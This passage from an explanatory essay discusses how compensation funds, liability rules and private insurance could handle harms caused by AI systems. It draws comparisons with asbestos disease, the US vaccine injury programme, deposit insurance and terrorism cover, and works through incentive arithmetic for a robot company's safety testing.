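Work-related diseases come closest to that problem. A worker who breathes in asbestos may not fall ill for thirty years. By then, the employer may have closed, and the managers who chose the material will have moved on. Even a premium that matched the employer's record perfectly would rise too late to influence those managers. Many AI failures should be easier to deal with because the harm is immediate and logged, as when a robot hits somebody. Slow harms would be more like asbestos disease, for example if a tutoring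 program gradually made children worse at reading.

The motor studies may understate how much liability affects AI companies. Drivers have a strong reason to take care under any liability rule, because they may die in a crash. A robot company's executives are not injured when its robots cause accidents, and the company can calculate what each rule will cost it. The studies may also overstate the danger of sharing losses, because no-fault schemes, unlike loss sharing, excuse careless people, and nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

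### A fund for AI accidents

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It would pay them quickly if a lawsuit would probably fail because the system's behaviour or the harm was unforeseeable, or if suing would be too expensive or complicated. Ordinary liability would still apply in other cases. The AI industry would pay for some or all of the fund.

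They reject the simpler solution of strict liability for AI companies because they think it would punish innovation too heavily and avoid the problem of foreseeability instead of solving it. They also argue that companies can't calculate their risks while nobody knows how courts will treat unforeseeable harm. A fund would help because a company would know its contribution in advance. The woman with the broken hip could receive her $100,000 without having to find a flaw in the company's precautions.

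The United States has run a fund like this for vaccines since 1988. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had driven two of its three American makers out of the market. The third was Lederle, the company from the tetracycline case, which estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, at a rate of 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. Total awards had passed $5 billion by 2025.

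Applicants do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If an injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the applicant has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, which is often the hardest part of a claim.

So even this fund works best for side effects that doctors already know about. An AI fund with a similar table could list collisions and false accusations, but somebody would have to update it whenever systems failed in a new way. Proving causation might be easy when a robot hits a pedestrian and very hard when a chatbot is one of several influences on a depressed user.

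The vaccine tax gives manufacturers no reason to look for side effects, because a company that makes its measles vaccine safer pays the same 75 cents as before. Side effects are found in other ways. Regulators require trials before approval, and the law that created the fund also made doctors report certain reactions. In 1999, reports of bowel obstructions in babies led the maker of a new rotavirus vaccine to withdraw it about a year after its approval. If a country copied the fund for AI without the trials and reporting, it would leave out the parts of the system that do more for safety than the fund does.

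### Why the method of payment matters

Take the robot company's simulations again. Including any repairs, they cost an expected $0.7 million and prevent an expected $1 million of injuries.

Suppose ten similar companies pay equally into a fund that compensates all the victims. If one of them runs the simulations, the fund's expected payouts fall by $1 million, but that company's contribution falls by only $0.1 million. The company would spend $0.7 million mainly to benefit its competitors. If the law fixes the levy, as it does for vaccines, the company would save nothing.

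The fund could instead base a company's contribution on its testing. Suppose a company pays $1 million if it has not run the simulations, and $0.2 million if it has run them and fixed any problems they revealed. Testing now costs it $0.9 million, including the contribution, so it runs the tests. The discount has to depend on the repairs as well, or a company could collect it without fixing anything.

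Charging companies according to their incidents can also give them a reason to test. If the fund later recovers 80 per cent of each payout from the company whose robot caused the injury, a company that skips the simulations expects to pay $0.8 million, so testing is again cheaper. If the fund recovers only half, the company will not test. The recovery rate has the same effect on the company as σ, but the victim receives full compensation whatever the rate. This removes the objection that sharing losses makes the woman bear part of the bill so that the company can bear less.

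| How the fund charges | Company's expected cost without tests | With tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Levy fixed by law | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| Equal shares among ten companies | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Discount for tests and repairs | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| Recovers 80% of payouts | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |

Companies can meet a testing requirement with tests that find little, and serious accidents may be too rare to show which companies are dangerous. Quebec's insurer avoided much of the problem of rare accidents by counting offences. An AI fund could count near misses, such as when a remote operator has to stop a robot from hitting someone. But Quebec's police recorded the offences, while a robot company would report its own near misses and pay more for each one it reported. The fund would need direct access to the company's logs, or would have to penalize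 companies more for hiding an incident than for having one.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi model their fund on the guarantee schemes that protect bank customers, which have had the same problem. Until 1993, the American deposit insurance fund charged all banks the same rate regardless of risk, so a bank that lent recklessly paid no more than a cautious one with the same deposits. After a long series of bank failures, Congress ordered the fund to charge according to risk.

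### How insurers have treated AI

Private insurers could do much of what a fund would do if they accepted the risk, but in 2025 many were trying to avoid it. The Financial Times reported in November that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. One of Berkley's exclusions applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could rule out claims against almost any modern business. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions.

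Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or similar content. Insurers could add them to general business liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions may not apply to a delivery robot's vision software, which does not obviously generate such content.

In spring 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. It covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, but not losses from every wrong answer. If a chatbot answered correctly 95 per cent of the time when Armilla assessed it, and that later fell to 85 per cent, the policy could pay for the resulting claims.

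This kind of policy directly rewards predictability, because a company has to measure how often its system fails before anyone will insure it. It would do less for the robot company, because one swerve in millions of trips would hardly change the robot's measured error rate, even though the swerve broke somebody's hip.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. It has a reason to keep the standard demanding, because lenient audits lead to expensive claims. That reason is weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses while the company collects fees from the businesses it certifies.

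The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, although another source put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A company that insures itself keeps its full incentive to avoid accidents, at least up to the amount it can pay.

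Insurance can also make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that road deaths rose by 2 per cent for each percentage point that compulsory insurance cut from the share of uninsured drivers. The estimate is fragile, because they found no clear effect when they compared deaths directly with the passing of the laws. *On the Road Again* also finds, using American data from 1982 to 2006, that states requiring more insurance had higher death rates, other things being equal. Car insurers traditionally knew little about how their customers drove between accidents, but an AI insurer can ask for test results and logs before setting a price, and can cancel the policy if a company refuses to install an update.

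### Can anyone put a price on an unknown danger?

Insurers normally want to know how often a loss happens and how large it is. Faure and colleagues note that knowledge of a risk is usually considered a basic condition for insuring it. An insurer has no figures for a failure that has never occurred, and past figures may mislead when developers replace their models every few months. On this view, if a law requires AI companies to insure against unforeseeable harm, no insurer can sensibly sell them the cover.

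An insurer can price coverage without foreseeing each failure if it can reasonably estimate how much all the failures will cost together. A delivery company can't name any of the 370 rare street situations missing from its records, but it can expect to meet one every few days and can count how often they hurt someone. An insurer could do the same across many companies. It can also limit the cost of a wrong estimate by capping what it pays and setting a new price each year. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in the early 1990s that actuaries and underwriters asked for higher premiums when the odds of a loss were uncertain, but still quoted a price. This suggests that ignorance more often makes insurance expensive than impossible.

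The reply is much weaker if many systems fail together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering them all will almost always pay between $7 million and $13 million. But if every business uses the same AI model and one flaw causes all the losses at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An insurer with $50 million could safely cover the independent losses but would be ruined by the shared flaw, even though the average payout is $10 million a year in both cases.

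An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a faulty AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers also withdrew from covering terrorism, another danger with uncertain odds and potentially enormous losses. Congress brought them back in 2002 by requiring them to offer cover and promising that the government would pay most of the very largest losses.

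A similar government guarantee for AI could make insurance available, but developers would have less reason to prevent the failures that only the government pays for. The government could charge for the guarantee, and charge more to cover a model that thousands of businesses depend on. It would still have to estimate the chance of a failure that had never happened, but it could survive a bad estimate more easily than an insurer with $50 million.
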